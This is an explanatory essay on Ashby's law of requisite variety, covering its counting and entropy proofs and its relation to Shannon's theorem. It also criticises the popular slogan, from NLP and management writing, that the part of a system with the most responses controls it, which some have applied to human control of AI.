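# Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety and the Control of AI Systems

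## What did Ashby mean by variety, regulation and control?

The law of requisite variety is a theorem from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The law sets a lower limit on how much outcomes vary when a regulator with few responses faces many different disturbances. People often shorten it to the claim that the part of a system with the most available responses controls the system, and some have concluded from this that humans cannot control AI systems more capable than themselves. Both claims depend on Ashby's definitions of "variety", "regulation" and "control", which he used as technical terms with narrower meanings than the everyday words.

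Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who spent much of his career in hospital research, including as director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester from 1947 to 1959. In 1948 he built the homeostat, a machine that returned to equilibrium after a disturbance by trying new settings at random, and in 1952 he published *Design for a Brain*, on how a mechanism could adapt. He wrote his textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who had avoided the subject because they believed it required electronics and advanced mathematics. The book requires only elementary algebra. According to the preface, the purpose of the whole book is to find the principles to follow when trying to restore normal function to a sick organism of "fearful complexity", such as a human patient.

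In the opening chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby adopts the mathematician Norbert Wiener's definition of the field but changes the question that students of machines should ask. He wants them to ask what a machine does, whatever it is made of, and to consider all the behaviours it could produce before asking which one it will produce now. For example, earlier biologists had asked why a rabbit's ovum grows at all, and found answers in the energy stored in its fat. Ashby takes the energy for granted and asks why the ovum becomes a rabbit rather than a dog, a fish or a tumour. An answer has to identify what narrows the many possible outcomes to the one that occurs. Most of his vocabulary is for measuring such sets of possibilities and how much they are narrowed.

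### Variety and constraint

Ashby uses a story about a prisoner to show that information requires a set of possibilities. The prisoner's wife wants to tell him whether the police have caught his confederate. The warder forbids messages but lets her send a cup of coffee. Suspecting a code, he adds a lot of sugar and tells the prisoner he has done so, takes away any spoon, and relies on the canteen to serve only coffee at that hour. Once each feature of the cup can take only one form, the cup can't carry a message. The warder can block the message without breaking the code, but he has to think of every feature that might carry it.

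Variety is the number of distinguishable members in such a set. The sequence c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve letters and a variety of three. Ashby also uses the word for the base-2 logarithm of this number, measured in bits, and the meaning he intends is clear from context. A set with one member has a variety of 0 bits, a set with two has 1 bit, and a pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits. Logarithms are convenient here mainly because they turn multiplication into addition. A farmer who can tell eight breeds of chick apart, but not their sexes, distinguishes 3 bits. His wife, who can tell only their sexes, distinguishes 1 bit. Together they distinguish 4 bits, or sixteen classes.

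Ashby says that a constraint exists when the variety under one condition is smaller than the variety under another. British traffic lights have three lamps, each lit or unlit, which allows eight combinations, but only four occur in the normal sequence: red, red with yellow, green, and yellow. The constraint reduces the variety from 3 bits to 2. Ashby thought constraints important because an observer who knows of one can usually take advantage of it. Anti-aircraft gunners, for example, can predict where an aeroplane will be because it cannot jump from one point of the sky to another. If it could, even the best predictor would be useless. Counting everything a system might conceivably do therefore overstates what an opponent who knows its constraints has to prepare for, and the more the opponent knows about them, the greater the overstatement.

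The count also depends on the observer. If a semaphore has two arms, each with eight positions, someone standing close by can distinguish 64 combinations. From far away, an observer cannot tell which arm is which, so "A up, B down" looks the same as "A down, B up", and only 36 combinations remain distinct. Ashby concludes that variety is not an intrinsic property of a set, and that we may have to specify the observer and the observer's powers of discrimination for it to be well defined. Anyone who claims that one system has more variety than another should specify these for both systems.

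### Entropy and channel capacity

Counting treats all possibilities alike, even when some are rare. A coin has a variety of 1 bit whether it is fair or loaded, yet a person who knows that it lands heads nine times in ten has less to find out from each toss. Entropy, the measure that Claude Shannon introduced in his mathematical theory of communication, takes the probabilities into account. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

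H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, the loaded coin has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero. Entropy equals variety in bits when all the possibilities are equally likely, and is lower than variety otherwise.

Shannon's theory also deals with how much information survives transmission. Ashby borrows an example from him in which a line carries 0s and 1s in equal numbers, and ten symbols in every thousand arrive wrong. The error rate is one per cent, but the share of information lost is a different quantity. If someone cut the line and the recipient tossed a coin for each symbol, about half the symbols would still be right, even though no information had passed.

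The proper measure of the loss is the recipient's remaining uncertainty about the symbol sent after seeing the symbol received. Ashby calculates it by taking the entropy of the pairs (symbol sent, symbol received), 1.081 bits, and subtracting the entropy of the received symbols, 1.000 bits. Noise therefore destroys 0.081 bits per symbol, and 0.919 bits get through. For the cut line, all four pairs are equally likely, so the same calculation gives a loss of 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is all the information the sender supplied.

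Channel capacity is the most information, in bits per use, that a channel can carry. For the noisy line it is 0.919 bits, which the sender reaches by sending 0s and 1s equally often. Capacity limits the rate of communication more strictly than its accuracy. Ashby reports, without the proof, Shannon's result that a sender with enough spare capacity can encode messages so that errors become as rare as one likes, even over an unreliable channel. This adds delay, because the sender must let symbols accumulate before the coding works.

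### Regulation and the outcome table

Ashby illustrates regulation with a heated water-bath whose temperature should stay between 36 and 37°C while people add cold water, let in draughts and drop cold objects into it. A living room on a winter night has the same structure. Frost and open windows are disturbances, changes that would push the temperature away from what the household wants. The resulting temperature is the outcome. The household accepts anything from 18 to 20°C, and these temperatures form the acceptable set. The thermostat and the heater it switches are the regulator, which responds to disturbances to keep outcomes inside that set.

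An outcome table has a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. The temperatures below are invented for illustration.

| Disturbance | Heater off | Heater at half | Heater at full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild night | 19°C | 24°C | 29°C |
| Frost | 14°C | 19°C | 24°C |
| Frost, window open | 9°C | 14°C | 19°C |

Ashby asks the reader to imagine a game between two players. D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. R, for regulator, sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they cross is the outcome. R wins if the outcome is acceptable. In the living room example, R can always win by choosing "off" for the mild night, "half" for the frost and "full" for the open window. Neither player can change the table, which stands for what Ashby calls "the hard external world".

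Suppose now that the heater sticks at half. The room settles at 24, 19 or 14°C, and a person behind closed curtains could tell the weather from the thermometer. All of the variety in the disturbances, log₂ 3 or about 1.6 bits, has reached the room. With the thermostat working, the thermometer reads 19°C every night, and the person can't infer the weather from it. For Ashby, a good regulator blocks this flow of variety from disturbances to outcomes. Of two water-baths tested for a day against similar disturbances, he would buy the one whose temperature record gave him no information about what had happened to it. A regulator must also hold the right value, since a room that stayed at 9°C in all weathers would block the flow just as completely.

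In the game, R sees the disturbance before choosing its move, but an ordinary thermostat measures the room's temperature and acts only after the room has begun to cool, so a little of the disturbance always gets through. Ashby devotes a chapter to regulators like the thermostat, which he calls error-controlled.

Some regulators need no information about the disturbance. A tortoise's shell reduces bites, blows and knocks to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. Ashby's example of the opposite extreme is a fencer without armour, who must watch his opponent closely and meet each thrust with a suitable parry. If he is good enough, he ends the duel with about the same blood volume as if he had not fought. Both defences block variety, but only the fencer needs a different response to each attack.

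Holding an outcome steady can require constant movement. A driver on a winding lane keeps the car at almost the same distance from the verge by continually turning the wheel. Ashby treats a moving target the same way, since making x copy y means holding the difference x − y at zero. His theory therefore covers pursuit and imitation as well as standing still.

Setting up the table takes judgement. Dividing the three kinds of night into thirty, or reading the thermometer to a tenth of a degree, would change the varieties even though the house stayed the same. The boundary between the disturbances and the table can also move. If the mains voltage fluctuates, the same frost and heater setting will give different temperatures on different nights, and the table will no longer have one outcome in each cell. Ashby's remedy is to redraw the boundary and count the voltage among the disturbances. He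 adds that this removes no noise by itself, but it does show what the regulator has to deal with. A regulator that copes with both frost and voltage will have to be more complex than one that copes with frost alone.

### Control

So far the acceptable set has been fixed in advance. Ashby reserves "control" for the choice of it. He adds to his diagram a controller, C, who decides which outcome is to be the target, and whom the regulator must obey. In the living room the householder who turns the dial is the controller, and the thermostat regulates. His own table for the purpose has three disturbances, three responses and three outcomes:

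| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If the controller wants outcome a, the regulator responds to disturbances 1, 2 and 3 with β, α and γ. For b, the responses are α, γ and β, and for c they are γ, β and α. The regulator therefore needs to know both which disturbance has occurred and which target the controller has set. It can then produce any of the three outcomes, or a sequence such as a, b, a, c, c, a, whatever disturbances occur. This is why Ashby held that perfect regulation makes complete control possible. Without a regulator, the disturbances would affect the outcome along with the controller's choices. Perfect regulation removes that interference, so the regulator and table together act as a channel that carries the controller's choices to the outcome in full.

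The controller and the regulator need very different abilities. A householder can set the thermostat once and sleep through a frost without knowing about it, because the thermostat and heater respond to the weather. A regulator may be very good at holding a target that it had no part in choosing. In the diagram, it obeys the controller because Ashby stipulates that it does. His theory of regulation measures how well a regulator can hold a target, and assumes that this target is the one the controller set.

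Control in this sense is also limited by what the regulator can achieve. If the householder asks for 23 to 25°C, the heater can reach it on a mild night or in a frost, but with the window open it cannot get the room above 19°C. Ashby makes the same point with a larger table of five disturbances and four responses, taking the outcomes a, b, c and d in turn as targets. Every row contains an a and a d, so a controller can always get either one. Two of the rows contain no b, so b is available only under the other three disturbances. The outcome c appears nowhere in the table, so the regulator cannot produce it.

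## What does the law of requisite variety prove?

In these examples, whether a regulator can hold a target depends on the table's entries. Ashby wanted a result that covered many tables, so he set aside those that make the regulator's task too easy. If the same outcome appears in several rows of a column, the regulator can meet several disturbances with one response and the outcome will not change. He kept only the tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. In these, two different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the regulator responds to both in the same way. In the living-room table, for example, the three kinds of night give three different temperatures at any one heater setting.

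### The counting form

Suppose a table of this kind has m rows, one for each disturbance, and c columns, one for each response. The regulator settles on one response to each disturbance, and over time every disturbance occurs at least once. Let n be the number of different outcomes that result. The law of requisite variety is then

n ≥ m / c.

The proof starts with any single outcome, which appears at most once in each of the c columns, so at most c disturbances can lead to it. At most n × c disturbances can therefore lead to the n outcomes. Each of the m disturbances leads to some outcome, so n × c is at least m, and dividing by c shows that n is at least m/c.

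In his own proof, Ashby imagines the regulator going down the table and marking one cell in each row, with the aim of marking as few different outcomes as possible. After marking an outcome in the first row, it can mark the same outcome in the second row only by moving to another column, because no column contains the same outcome twice. Each further row with that outcome uses up another column. After c rows, every column has been used, so the next row must add a new outcome.

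A regulator with only one response therefore lets through all the variety of the disturbances. With two responses it can at best halve the number of outcomes, and with three it can at best cut the number to a third. If V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Ashby put the law more picturesquely as "variety can destroy variety". He thought the simple cases were too obvious to need a law. For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that all differ in exposure and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make all the negatives equally dense and sharp.

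The law gives a minimum that the regulator may not be able to reach with a given table. Suppose there are six disturbances, numbered 0 to 5, and that disturbance d and response r produce the outcome (d − r) mod 6, which wraps around so that 0 − 1 gives 5.

| Disturbance | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
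| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the regulator's responses are 0, 2 and 4, the bound is 6/3 = 2 outcomes. The regulator reaches it by answering each even disturbance with the same number, which gives 0, and each odd disturbance with the number below, which gives 1. If the responses are 0, 1 and 3 instead, the bound is still 2, but the regulator can do no better than three outcomes. It can get outcome 0 for disturbances 0, 1 and 3, but no single outcome is available for all of the remaining disturbances. Disturbance 2 can lead to 2, 1 or 5, disturbance 4 to 4, 3 or 1, and disturbance 5 to 5, 4 or 2. The same problem arises if the regulator starts with any other outcome, because the pattern is the same all the way round the clock. Having enough responses is therefore necessary for good regulation but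 not sufficient.

The regulator also cannot reach the bound in the table that Ashby prints to illustrate his proof. The table has nine disturbances and three responses, so the bound is 9/3 = 3. Disturbance 1 allows only the outcomes f or k, disturbance 4 only b, 5 only c or q, 6 only h or m, and 7 only d or j. No two of these five disturbances share an outcome, so they produce five different outcomes whatever the regulator does. The other four need not add any more, since k is available against 2 and 3, j against 8 and h against 9, so the lowest variety the regulator can achieve is five. This does not contradict Ashby, because his proof gives only the lowest variety possible in the most favourable case.

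Later writers have sometimes dropped that qualification. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, write the law as an equation: the minimum variety of outcomes equals V(D) − V(R), or zero if that is negative. Ashby wrote in summary that the minimum "is" V(D) − V(R), which is easy to read as an equation. For the clock table with responses 0, 1 and 3, the equation gives 1 bit, or two outcomes, but the true minimum is three.

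### The entropy form

Ashby proved the law again with Shannon's entropies, so that it also covers disturbances that are not equally likely. D, R and E now stand for the disturbance, the response and the outcome, each with its own probabilities. A vertical bar means "given", so H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. Ashby puts the known variable in a subscript instead. The proof has four steps.

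1. No outcome repeats within a column. If the response stays the same, different disturbances therefore give different outcomes, and the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).
2. The uncertainty about the disturbance and the response together does not depend on which of them one learns first: H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
3. Replacing H(D|R) on the right with H(E|R), which is at least as large, gives H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R). The right-hand side is now the joint entropy of the response and the outcome, H(R,E).
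4. A pair of variables never has more entropy than its two members added together, so H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

Putting steps 3 and 4 together and moving H(R) to the other side gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The term H(R|D) is zero when the regulator always meets the same disturbance with the same response, as *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) also states in modern notation. In that case the bound falls to H(D) − H(R), which has the same form as the counting version.

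If the regulator's responses are partly random, the term is positive and the bound rises. Suppose all six disturbances in the clock table are equally likely, and the regulator chooses among 0, 2 and 4 by rolling a die, without looking at the disturbance. It uses three responses, so H(R) is about 1.58 bits. But knowing the disturbance doesn't help predict the response, so H(R|D) is also 1.58 bits and the two terms cancel. The outcomes are as varied as if the regulator had done nothing. The regulator's variety lowers the bound only by H(R) − H(R|D), the part that depends on the disturbance.

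Even a response that depends on the disturbance may be the wrong one. A thermostat with its wires crossed might put the heater at full on a mild night, at half in a frost, and off when someone opens a window in a frost. Each disturbance gets its own fixed response, so the lower bound on the outcome's entropy is zero, yet the room ends up at 29, 19 and 9°C respectively. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a page in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, addresses this problem with a separate principle that a regulator must know which of its actions to select against each disturbance. Ashby's inequality measures how closely the responses follow the disturbances, so it gives the same bound for a consistently wrong rule as for a correct one that follows them equally closely.

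### When outcomes repeat

Many real tables contain repeats. Ashby extends the law to them by supposing that an outcome can appear k times in a column instead of once. Each outcome can then account for k × c disturbances, where before it could account for only c. The rest of the counting proof goes through unchanged and gives

n ≥ m / (k × c), or in bits V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k.

The bound also holds if k is the largest number of repeats and some outcomes repeat less often. In the entropy version, step 1 becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, where K is at most log₂ k, and the final bound is lower by K.

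Ashby's table of five disturbances and four responses, in which a regulator could always get outcome a or d, shows how much difference this can make. These are the responses that produce a:

| Disturbance | Responses that produce a |
|---|---|
| 1 | γ or δ |
| 2 | α or γ |
| 3 | β, γ or δ |
| 4 | γ only |
| 5 | β only |

If the target is a, the response γ produces it against the first four disturbances and β produces it against the fifth, so two responses hold the outcome constant against all five. The version of the law without k, which would require five responses, does not apply here because γ produces the same outcome against four different disturbances. With k = 4 and two responses, the lower bound on the number of outcomes is 5/8, so the law allows a single outcome.

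In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn attribute K to buffering, a reduction in variety that happens without any action from the regulator. They point out that people often cite a stronger law, in which the controlling system must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, and that this "does not hold in general" because it leaves out K. Their example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment, though it can only increase or decrease its random movement. The example is not purely one of buffering, since the bacterium acts repeatedly. Over ten successive moments, two actions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, so repetition may explain some of its success.

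The strong version is still in use. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which surveys classical cybernetics for builders of AI agents, states the law as the claim that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances. This is true for tables without repeats if the regulator must hold a single outcome, but it can be false for a table with repeats, as in the example of γ and β above.

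A controller's tolerance lowers the requirement further. Suppose the acceptable set contains a outcomes. Successful regulation needs n to be no larger than a, so the number of responses must satisfy

c ≥ m / (k × a).

In one example, a regulator faces 600 disturbances, 10 outcomes are acceptable, and each outcome appears at most 20 times in a column of the table. Each response can then handle at most 10 × 20 = 200 disturbances, so the regulator needs at least 600/200 = 3 responses. If no outcome repeated within a column and only one were acceptable, it would need at least 600. The number of disturbances alone therefore doesn't determine how many responses a regulator needs.

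### The regulator as a channel

Shannon had already proved a similar limit for communication. Theorem 10 of his *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) is about correcting messages sent over a noisy line. An observer who sees both the sent and received messages reports the errors to the recipient over a separate line, the correction channel. Shannon proved that this channel can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if its capacity equals the information lost to noise, but not if its capacity is smaller. At a thousand symbols a second, the line that lost 0.081 bits per symbol would need 81 bits of correction a second.

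The proof that a smaller channel must fail is short. Call the message sent x, the message received y and the correction signal z. Someone who has y is at least as uncertain about x and z together as about x alone, so H(x,z|y) ≥ H(x|y). The left-hand side equals H(z|y) + H(x|y,z), and H(z|y) cannot be more than H(z). Therefore

H(x|y,z) ≥ H(x|y) − H(z).

The uncertainty left after correction is at least the uncertainty before it minus the entropy of the correction signal. This has the same form as H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R). Ashby matched Shannon's noise to the disturbance and Shannon's correction channel to the regulator. The message in this mapping has zero entropy, because regulation amounts to "transmitting" a constant.

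*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* describes Ashby's law as a generalisation of Shannon's theorem, while Heylighen and Joslyn, at Principia Cybernetica Web, call the two isomorphic, meaning that they share the same form. Ashby's law matches only the negative half of Shannon's theorem, that a channel with too little capacity must fail. Shannon also proved that a channel with enough capacity can succeed, provided that the sender may choose the coding and accept some delay. Ashby's regulator cannot choose its table, and in the clock table no strategy using only the responses 0, 1 and 3 can achieve the bound.

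Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. This follows from the entropy form of the law, because H(R) − H(R|D) is the information that the response carries about the disturbance, and this cannot exceed the capacity C of the channel from disturbance to response. Hence H(E) ≥ H(D) − C, an inequality that *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* also gives.

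In this form, the law can limit even a regulator that has plenty of responses. Suppose the regulator in the clock table can use all six responses, 0 to 5, but receives only 1 bit of information, which is whether the disturbance is below 3. The disturbances have 2.58 bits, so at least 1.58 bits must reach the outcome, which means at least three outcomes. The regulator can get exactly three by answering 0 to the low disturbances and 3 to the high ones. The other four responses can't reduce that number, because the regulator lacks the information to choose when to use them.

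In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces an enemy with ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives at most 576,000 bits a day against the enemy's ten million, so he cannot achieve complete regulation. He could not achieve it even with perfect intelligence, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. In another exercise, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second, which amounts to 10 bits a second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres carrying 20 bits a second each, or two hundred times the capacity it needs. The calculation shows that the insect will not die because its optic nerve carries too little information,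 but it does not show that the insect has a suitable response to every danger.

### Very complex systems

Ashby believed the law would be most useful where intuition gives no answer, above all for very large systems. One of his examples was Hitler's control over Germany, which people commonly described as total. Ashby wrote that, by the law, Hitler's power of regulation amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the claim would have to be tested, and that its chief virtue for the time being was that it was exact. The figure covers only what one man could take in and respond to, and leaves out the officials and soldiers who see and decide a great deal on a dictator's behalf.

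*Requisite Variety and Its Implications*, which Ashby published in 1958 and Springer reprinted in 1991, discusses what several people can do together. Ashby thought that the limited amount of information an individual can process puts a firm limit on how much one person can regulate. A team of n people may have a much higher limit, perhaps n times as high, but only if it is efficiently organised. He thought people had understood very little about organisation until shortly before he wrote the paper.

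The law lets us state what efficient organisation has to achieve. Two people with three responses each have nine pairs of responses between them, or 3.17 bits, twice the 1.58 bits that either has alone. They have all nine only if each is free to act differently from the other. If they always do the same thing, or if one copies the other's reports without looking, they have only three distinct pairs, no more than the number of responses one person has alone. To reach n times the individual limit, the members of a team must observe different things, respond in different ways, and have a table of outcomes in which their combined responses lead to useful results. The law thus leaves open whether a group that divides the work well could regulate a system too complex for any one regulator.

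### What the law assumes

Ashby stressed that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. No new machine or material could overturn it, because it concerns which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table. In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls the concept a limited tautology and argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary cases and may miss options when they design controllers. The two positions are compatible. The theorem is certain, but only observation can show whether a particular heater, army or machine satisfies its assumptions, and so whether the theorem applies.

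In Ashby's game, the regulator sees the disturbance before it responds. The minimum still holds for a regulator that sees less, or sees it late, but such a regulator will usually do worse than the minimum. A regulator's response must also arrive in time and be strong enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do, and holds that Ashby's law refers to effective variety. A heater lacks the variety it needs if it is too weak for a blizzard or comes on an hour after the pipes have frozen, however many settings it has. Counting the responses on a list is therefore likely to overstate a regulator's variety.

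The table must also stay the same during the game. A household that insulates its walls has changed the table. Frost and mild weather now give almost the same indoor temperature, so outcomes repeat more often, k rises, and the same heater can cope with more kinds of weather. The law sets no limit on such improvements. It is harder to deal with a table that changes because of the regulator's own actions. Cody and colleagues raise this problem for AI systems, which affect their own later inputs by acting on their surroundings, so engineers may be unable to treat inputs as independent of outputs. The disturbances a regulator faces may then depend on its earlier actions, and a single table can represent this only if its rows and columns stand for whole sequences of events.

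Ashby's basic table can also represent more complicated cases. A cyclist has to deal with traffic and gusts of wind at once, and a row of the table can stand for a combination of the two. For a railway signalman, a row can be a whole pattern of trains arriving, and the outcome can be a pattern of trains leaving without a collision. If nobody can make a machine start from a standard state, its starting state can be treated as another disturbance. But combining disturbances multiplies the number of rows, so ten traffic situations and five kinds of gust make fifty. A regulator may need correspondingly more responses, unless many of the rows lead to the same outcome.

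Finally, disturbances count as different under the law only if they affect outcomes differently. Suppose an observer divides each kind of night into ten by the phase of the moon, which has no effect on the room. The number of rows and k both increase tenfold, because each temperature now appears ten times as often in every column, so the bound m / (k × c) does not change. An observer who counts the new rows but leaves k at 1 would wrongly conclude that the household needs a heater with ten times as many settings.

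*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) makes a related criticism of Ashby's examples, in which each action of the environment requires its own specific reaction. The law doesn't distinguish between scales, so a disturbance that affects a whole system counts the same as one that affects a small part. The paper proposes a multiscale version, in which limited information can still be useful if it concerns the right scale. A controller who cares only about large effects can treat many small disturbances as a single row of the outcome table, so the number of rows counted against a regulator depends partly on what the controller is willing to ignore.

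## Does the part with the most available responses control the system?

Ashby's inequality gives the lowest variety of outcomes that a regulator can achieve against a given set of disturbances. The popular version is instead a prediction about which part of a system will control the rest. This version spread mainly through psychotherapy training and management writing.

### How the slogan spread

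*Frogs into Princes* (1979), a book of edited transcripts from Richard Bandler and John Grinder's seminars for therapists, contains an early statement of this claim. Bandler and Grinder founded neuro-linguistic programming (NLP), a set of techniques for therapy and persuasion. They tell their audience that cybernetics has a law of requisite variety, by which the element of any system of people or machines "with the widest range of variability will be the controlling element". They add that therapists who restrict their own behaviour lose requisite variety.

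Bandler and Grinder's main examples come from mental hospitals, where the staff follow a professional ethic and the patients do not. They think this gives the patients more ways to get a reaction and so to control the situation. In one story, a group of psychiatrists walk into a day room at a hospital in Napa, California, and all begin to whisper to avoid disturbing a catatonic patient. Bandler and Grinder conclude that the patient had more requisite variety than the professionals. But a catatonic patient barely moves or speaks, so he probably had the smallest range of behaviour of anyone there. The psychiatrists whispered because of what they believed about him. If he did control them, the story is evidence against the claim that the part with the most available responses controls the system.

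On another visit to the ward, one of the two men stamped on the catatonic patient's foot, and the patient jumped up and told him not to do it. An unusual response had worked where the usual ones had failed, which is a good reason to have more responses available. But it was still a single response, and it worked only in the sense that the patient reacted. Ashby's regulator succeeds only if the outcome is in the acceptable set. A hospital that wants its patients unharmed has good reason to forbid staff from stamping on their feet, even though the rule reduces the staff's variety.

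The book's practical advice is closer to Ashby's law. Bandler and Grinder tell therapists to identify situations that recur in their work, prepare at least three responses to each, and do something else whenever the current response isn't working. This advice matches responses to situations, and it assumes that the therapist knows what would count as working.

Robert Dilts, another NLP author, included a section on a common misrepresentation of Ashby's law in a 1998 text, but the slogan has survived in NLP training. According to Landsiedel's *Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety as a Principle of Effective Control*, an entry in a training company's lexicon, the person with the most options for thinking and behaving "usually" has the greatest influence. The word "usually" makes the claim more plausible but also turns it into a claim about how people behave, which needs evidence from observation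 and cannot follow from a theorem about tables.

*The Architecture of Requisite Variety* (Lowe and Tinker, 1976) used cybernetics to model how managers control a firm and what information they need to do so. The best-known application of Ashby's law in management is the viable system model of Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, which describes what an organisation needs in order to survive. Achterbergh and Vriens list the law among the model's foundations, together with attenuation and amplification. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches managers, as when a shop stops taking special orders. Amplification extends what managers can do, for instance by training fifty clerks to handle complaints. A manager who uses both doesn't have to match the customers' variety personally.

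Shorter accounts often leave this out. Meaning Guide's *Requisite visual variety* (2019) tells managers that to control something they must be able to match its number of states. Businessballs, a management-training website, reports that some writers say a winning football team operates with more variety than the losing team. Think Insights' *Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety* is closer to the original because it compares the variety of situations with the variety of responses a controller can produce. Berrisford's *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (2019) calls applying the law to human institutions "more art than science".

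Ashby's memorable phrasing may have made the change easier. The Cybernetics Society notes that people usually state the law as "Variety absorbs Variety", whereas Ashby's own picturesque version begins "only variety in R can force down variety due to D", where R is the regulator and D is the disturbance. Without those letters, readers can apply the law to any two parties, and it looks like a rule for predicting which one will win.

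### Where the slogan departs from the theorem

The theorem shows that a regulator with too few responses must fail. The slogan's further claim, that whoever has the most responses will succeed, doesn't follow. Suppose a thermostat keeps a house at 19°C in all weathers by choosing correctly among three heater settings, which are all the house needs. The householder then replaces it with a child who turns a dial with a hundred settings at random. The child has far more responses, but the temperature now changes even when the weather doesn't. Some academics make a similar leap. Geoghegan and Pangaro hold that they can use Ashby's formalism to work out what a company needs in order to survive as its market changes, and what would be enough to ensure that it does. The law of requisite variety supplies only a necessary condition, so any sufficient one would have to come from some other part of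 Ashby's work.

The slogan is also wrong to compare the total repertoires of two parties. Ashby compares a regulator's responses with the disturbances it has to counter. For example, if a lock has five pins and each can have any of ten lengths, there are 100,000 possible keys. A burglar who carries all of them except the right one has far more variety than the lock, but the lock stays shut whichever key the burglar tries. In the terms of the theorem, the outcome "shut" appears 99,999 times in the same column, so one response is enough.

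Scholars sometimes make this comparison too. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, Gershenson (2014) states the law as requiring an active controller to have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. His example is an industrial robot that installs four types of screw, so it must distinguish at least four situations and act accordingly. If the factory adds two more types, the robot must distinguish six. The example is sound because each type needs its own treatment. The screws also differ in scratches, age and batch, but the robot can ignore these differences. Gershenson's general statement includes them, although his example counts only differences that require a different action.

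An opponent's behaviour can be the disturbance. For a football team's defence, the other side's attacks are the disturbances and the acceptable outcome is that no goal is scored. If the attacks vary enough, and different attacks need different defensive moves, a defence with few moves will let some of them through. The attack has a second table, in which the defenders' moves are the disturbances and the acceptable outcome is a goal. The result in either table does not depend on which team has more moves, since a team with one move that works against every defence it meets needs no others.

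Finally, the slogan leaves out the goal, and without one it is unclear what "controlling the system" means. A taxi passenger chooses between going home and going to the office, and the driver makes thousands of different movements of the wheel and pedals on the way. By the slogan, the driver controls the system. This is right if the outcome is the car's position in its lane, but wrong if the outcome is where the car stops. In Ashby's sense, the passenger is a controller, who sets the target, and the driver is a regulator, who works towards it. The number of movements each can make doesn't explain why the driver goes along with the passenger's choice. That has more to do with the fare, and so with power in the ordinary sense.

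The slogan is partly true. If a regulator gains a new response and the rest of the outcome table stays the same, the best result it could achieve cannot get worse, because it can always leave the new response unused. Heylighen and Joslyn go further on the Principia Cybernetica Web, arguing that a system should always try to maximise its internal variety because the variety of possible disturbances is unlimited. The inequality doesn't support such general advice, because it leaves out the time it takes to learn new responses and the money it takes to maintain them. A regulator with more options also has more ways to choose badly. For example, a hospital might save more lives by drilling its staff in one procedure for cardiac arrest than by teaching them twelve.

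### Is the law only a tautology?

Dewhurst's objection that requisite variety is a limited tautology is strongest against explanations people give after the event. A tautology is true because of what its terms mean, so no observation could refute it. Suppose a consultant says that one company went bankrupt because it lacked requisite variety, and that its rival survived because it had enough. If the consultant's only evidence about their variety is that one failed and the other survived, the explanation would have fitted any result and adds no information. The football example has the same weakness if the only sign that the winners' attacks were "too varied" is that they scored more goals.

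To avoid this, an investigator has to count the disturbances, the responses and the repeated outcomes before the result is known. The law then gives a definite minimum for that case. If the regulator does better than the minimum, the investigator looks for a mistake in the counts instead of rejecting the law. Perhaps some of the disturbances never occurred, or several had the same effect. Similarly, a shopkeeper whose till is short suspects theft or a miscount and doesn't question the rules of addition.

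A statement of this kind can still be useful. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a page in the online notebooks of the statistician Cosma Shalizi, describes the law as a very simple theorem of information theory with "truly profound consequences". The main consequence for design is that some projects cannot succeed, however ingenious the designer. The theorem also allows remedies other than adding responses, such as insulating a house or accepting a wider range of temperatures.

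Dewhurst's worry about missed design options applies to people who take "only variety can destroy variety" literally. A designer who thought only about adding responses might build a robot arm to catch a ball released inside a bowl and put it in the middle, where it would settle anyway.

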